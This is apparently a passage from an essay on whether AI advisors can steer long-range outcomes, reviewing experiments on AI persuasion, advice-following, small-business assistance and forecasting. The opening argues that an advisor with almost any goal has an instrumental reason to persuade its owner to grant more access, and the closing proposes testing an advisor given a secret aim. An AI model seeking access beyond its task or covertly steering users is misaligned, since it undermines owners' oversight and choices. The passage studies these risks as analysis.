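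Asking for more access can be worthwhile even if it delays everything else. Suppose an advisor helps with one decision a week for a year. It gets 60 per cent of them right using the owner's descriptions and would get 80 per cent right with access to her accounts. If it spends the first four weeks trying to persuade her instead of helping with decisions, it loses an average of 2.4 good decisions. If she agrees, it gains an average of 0.2 good decisions a week for the other 48 weeks, or 9.6 in total. On average, the attempt gains more than it loses if she has more than a 25 per cent chance of agreeing. An advisor that expected to help for only a month would gain nothing, because it would spend the whole month trying to persuade her.

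This arithmetic doesn't depend on the advisor's goal. Better observation would help it save the café or do something the owner would hate. Almost any long-range goal therefore gives an advisor a reason to seek more access. A request made for a bad reason can look exactly like a helpful one.

People have more control over this step than over most of the others. The owner can see the request, refuse it, grant access to some accounts and not others, or withdraw it later. Access also shortened the café's loop by only five days, and it can't reveal facts that were never recorded. An advisor that needs access before it can steer has conceded part of the rejoinder, since it couldn't do the job while confined.

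In the discussion of Heninger's pinball essay, one reader compared people's advantages over an AI to extra stones in the board game Go. Even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones, and people who control an AI's information and tools start with many. Another reader answered that people who don't worry about AI are giving it as many stones as they can. The comparison fits observation well, because an owner who is tired of typing in her takings every evening will probably connect the till to the advisor herself, whether or not it asks.

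## What advisors have been measured to change

Connecting the till lets an advisor see more of the café, but only an experiment can show whether the café does better as a result. By late 2026 researchers had run several large experiments on advice and persuasion by AI. Some recorded what people said afterwards, such as how strongly they agreed with a policy, while others recorded what people did, such as giving money to a charity or cutting a price. People often cite these experiments together as evidence that AI can steer events, but advice steers events only if it makes an outcome that somebody chose beforehand more likely.

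Evidence that advice changes what people say or do doesn't establish that it brings about a chosen outcome. Suppose an advisor convinces half its users that they should look for a better job. Half of those start applying, which raises each applicant's chance of having a better job within a year by 20 percentage points. The advice has then raised the average user's chance by 5 points (0.5 × 0.5 × 20). If nobody is hiring, the advice doesn't raise that chance at all, but a survey of users' opinions or a count of their applications would give the same result.

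### Opinions after fourteen minutes

The best evidence on changing opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges.

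| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

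Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

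A live conversation gives a persuader very fast feedback, since each reply shows how the last message was received. The evidence suggests that the AI outperformed coached debaters because it could say more, rather than because it read these replies better. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. It still took part in 6.4 exchanges per conversation, against 6.5 without the restriction, so it had almost as many replies to learn from. But it had less room for factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

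Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions shifted. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the shift, and the restricted AI also made people feel less understood. But if the AI was more persuasive because it said more, then restricting what an advisor can observe would do little to weaken this kind of influence. Listeners' own judgement apparently wouldn't weaken it much either, since their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

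Most of the persuasive effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Opinions in this experiment behaved rather like a system with an attractor, moving back toward their earlier positions once the persuasion ended.

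If the AI's effect fades at a steady rate, those figures imply that it halves about every three and a half months. An advisor trying to keep a majority in favour of something would therefore have to keep talking to people. Many assistants talk to the same users every week, but nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether the conversations stop working. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. The answer probably matters more for long-range steering than the size of the first shift does.

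### Money they could have kept

Donating money is stronger evidence of influence than moving a slider. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

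The AI changed what people did, at least on the spot and for small sums. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice, and neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

A second study of donations found no clear effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who consulted the AI pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. These differences could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out that AI advice reduced pledges by about £10, but it found no evidence that AI advice increased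 them.

The difference in instructions probably explains much of the contrast. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise donations, while Maier and colleagues told theirs that somebody would ask for advice. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the sums it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It seems to have adapted to what people already wanted. The stakes also differed, and only the lottery study told participants whether their advisor was an AI or a person. More than a third of those with a human advisor didn't believe the advisor was human.

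People in the lottery study nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. A developer who trained on ratings like these, as OpenAI did before its GPT-4o update in 2025, would have counted the conversations as a success, but the ratings would have been a badly misleading measure of influence.

### Following advice on health, work and relationships

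Over weeks, an advisor can no longer observe the effects of its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied an advisor that had one conversation with each user and heard nothing from them afterwards. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of them answered questions about what they had done since.

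Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, and the figure stayed above 60 per cent even when the advice was high-stakes. In the control group, which received advice about hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed it, a difference of 16 percentage points. Both groups' figures are self-reported, and somebody who says she followed the advice to walk more may have been planning to do so anyway.

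Following the advice didn't make people better off than the control group. The researchers combined questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and social support into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the groups showed no detectable difference. People who followed advice did report larger improvements than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

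The trial also tested whether advisors do better when they know more about the user. Half the advisors on personal problems could see the user's demographic details, questionnaire answers and responses to questions about the problem. Their users followed the advice 77.7 per cent of the time, against 73.6 per cent for the others, and reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. But even these advisors improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues think the gain in compliance could be larger with a real assistant, which may know its user from hundreds of conversations.

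A more recent experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested that kind of memory over only five consecutive days, with 992 people talking to a language model about relationships each day. One group's model received a summary of all their earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a survey, and the third's started afresh each day. Feelings of closeness to the AI, and the belief that it was useful, depended more on the repeated conversations than on the information the model had about them. Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. These outcomes are mostly attitudes, so it remains unknown whether an advisor that remembers earlier conversations is better at preventing later quarrels.

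### Small businesses in Kenya

Profits are closer to the outcomes an advisor might be asked to bring about. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave about half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs unlimited use of a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp. The others received business guides, which people in such studies rarely use. The entrepreneurs' businesses ranged from poultry farms to shops offering internet access and printing. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups four times about revenues and profits.

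On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Performance changed by 0.05 or −0.01 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values, and either result could be due to chance. But the effect differed between stronger and weaker firms, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. Firms that had been doing better than the median before the trial gained about 15 per cent, while the weaker half lost about 8 per cent. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports a gain of over 15 per cent and a loss of nearly 10 per cent. The loss is more certain than the gain, because the stronger firms' results varied so much that their gain might be due to chance.

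The advice changed what people did. Entrepreneurs used more of the assistant's words when describing changes to their businesses, even after the researchers allowed for the words in the entrepreneurs' own questions. Among weaker firms, 39 per cent of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this by about 12 percentage points. Stronger firms were more likely to make specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming equipment in a cybercafé. Weaker and stronger firms had received similar suggestions, about two dozen each on average. Much depended on which suggestions people chose, as in the study by Bean and colleagues, where patients often picked the wrong condition from a chatbot's list.

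The assistant was a confined advisor because it had only what the entrepreneurs typed. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an entrepreneur's messages whether the firm was in the stronger or weaker half, and it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A better program might have found something, but the assistant can't have learned much from the messages about which kind of firm it was advising.

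That missing bit of information was valuable. If half the firms gain 15 per cent and half lose 8, the average gain is 3.5 per cent, too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. An advisor that could recognise the weaker firms and not advise them would raise the average to 7.5 per cent, and one that gave them better advice could raise it further. The advisor in the trial could have asked firms about their sales, but the researchers had told it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The trial therefore provides little evidence of what an advisor could achieve by asking first.

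GPT-4 was already an old model by 2026, and newer trials are under way. Cirera et al. (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plan to measure sales, profits and employment, with a final survey in 2027. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, have randomly assigned entrepreneurs in Kampala to use an AI mentor or not, and will survey them several times. Better models may well do better, but they will still need some way to tell which shops should cut their prices.

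### Predicting lives and hit songs

Evidence about longer periods comes from studies in which people tried to predict events but not to steer them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families. The outcomes were measured when the child was 15, and included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, from interviews between each child's birth and ninth birthday.

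Even the best predictions explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did nearly as well. Explaining 20 per cent of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent. If grades follow a bell curve, that is about 0.16 bits of information about each child's grades.

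This supports the unpredictability objection about forecasting, since thousands of facts and much statistical skill improved the predictions only slightly. But the teams had to predict six years ahead without seeing any data from the years between, and they couldn't influence the results. A school counsellor who sees a child's marks every term can arrange a tutor when they slip, even without having foreseen it, and the Challenge didn't test this kind of help.

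*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, an experiment on why success is hard to predict. About 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

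The worlds produced different hits. Song quality was judged by the choices of people who couldn't see the download counts. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. One song of middling quality came first in one world and fortieth in another. The variation came from people responding to one another, as in the beer game, where players' own orders caused the swings they blamed on customers. So even someone who knew every song and every listener's taste couldn't have predicted which song would win.

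Someone might still have been able to make a particular song win. In a later experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts turned the chart upside down, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real over time, but the very best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded less music overall. A single intervention with no later correction thus had lasting effects where the system was sensitive, but not where people's preferences were strong. However, the researchers controlled the chart that everyone saw, whereas a confined advisor would have had to persuade listeners and might not have learned which song was ahead.

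### What two sceptics expected

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the events are partly random. If trained people are already close to that limit, a more capable AI has little room to beat them. They predicted that this would hold for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and for persuading people to act against their own interests.

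By late 2025, AI had come close to the best humans at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. That summer, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the human entrants.

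The Institute extrapolated that language models would match superforecasters around November 2026. That would be consistent with the prediction that AI may match trained people but won't beat them by a meaningful margin. A clear and lasting lead over teams of good forecasters would refute the prediction. Even such a lead wouldn't settle whether AI can steer events, because forecasters in these contests aren't trying to change the events they predict. An advisor that accurately estimated an election candidate's chance of winning at 30 per cent would have a good starting point for a plan, but the plan could still fail.

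The persuasion results are stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism, although they don't refute the prediction as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people in tests of AI persuasion usually have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. They cited a test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and noted that people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, in which the bonus was £1 and nobody acted seriously against their own interests.

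AI has consistently beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, now looks weaker. They named speed as an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant in most areas. In text conversations, speed seems to have been responsible for most of the AI's advantage. They also said it was unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. An AI held to human speed only tied with the coached debaters, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor if speed shouldn't count, but an AI in real use has no reason to type that slowly.

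### A trial that would measure steering

None of these studies gave an advisor a target, let it work toward that target for a year or more, and compared the result with what would have happened otherwise. The Kenyan trial came closest, but it lasted only months, and the entrepreneurs set their own goals.

A better trial could recruit owners of small cafés and shops and ask each to name two goals that would please her equally, such as a third more lunch sales or a third more evening sales within 18 months. A coin toss would decide which one to pursue. Otherwise, owners might choose the goal they were about to reach anyway. The researchers would then randomly divide the owners into four groups:

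- owners who are told the chosen goal and given a printed business guide;
- owners who also get one detailed plan from an AI, with no further contact;
- owners who report to the AI in their own words every week and get new advice;
- owners whose AI can also read the till and the accounts.

After 18 months, the researchers would check the tills instead of relying on the owners' accounts. They would count how many in each group had reached the chosen goal and how many had reached the goal that lost the coin toss. If an advisor raised both counts equally, it would be improving businesses in general without much ability to steer them toward a particular goal.

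Comparing the groups would test the feedback reply. If shops that sent weekly reports did no better than shops given a single plan, correction based on users' accounts would add nothing. If they did much better, the reply would hold for a confined advisor, at least in shops. Any further gain when the advisor could read the till would show how much the owners' reports had left out. The researchers could also delay some of the advice by a fortnight to see how much worse the results were.

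The trial would have to be large. If 30 per cent of owners would reach their goal with only the guide, the trial would need about 350 owners per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 40 per cent, and about 1,400 per group for an increase to 35 per cent. Every trial so far could therefore have missed a modest ability to steer.

Testing whether an advisor could steer people toward something they hadn't chosen would be more delicate. Owners might agree in advance to let their advisor have a harmless secret aim, such as favouring one of two equally good suppliers, which the researchers would reveal at the end. Researchers couldn't run this kind of test on a national election, because it has only one result and nothing to compare it with. Several hundred school board elections would be more feasible, but voters could fairly object that nobody had asked for their consent.
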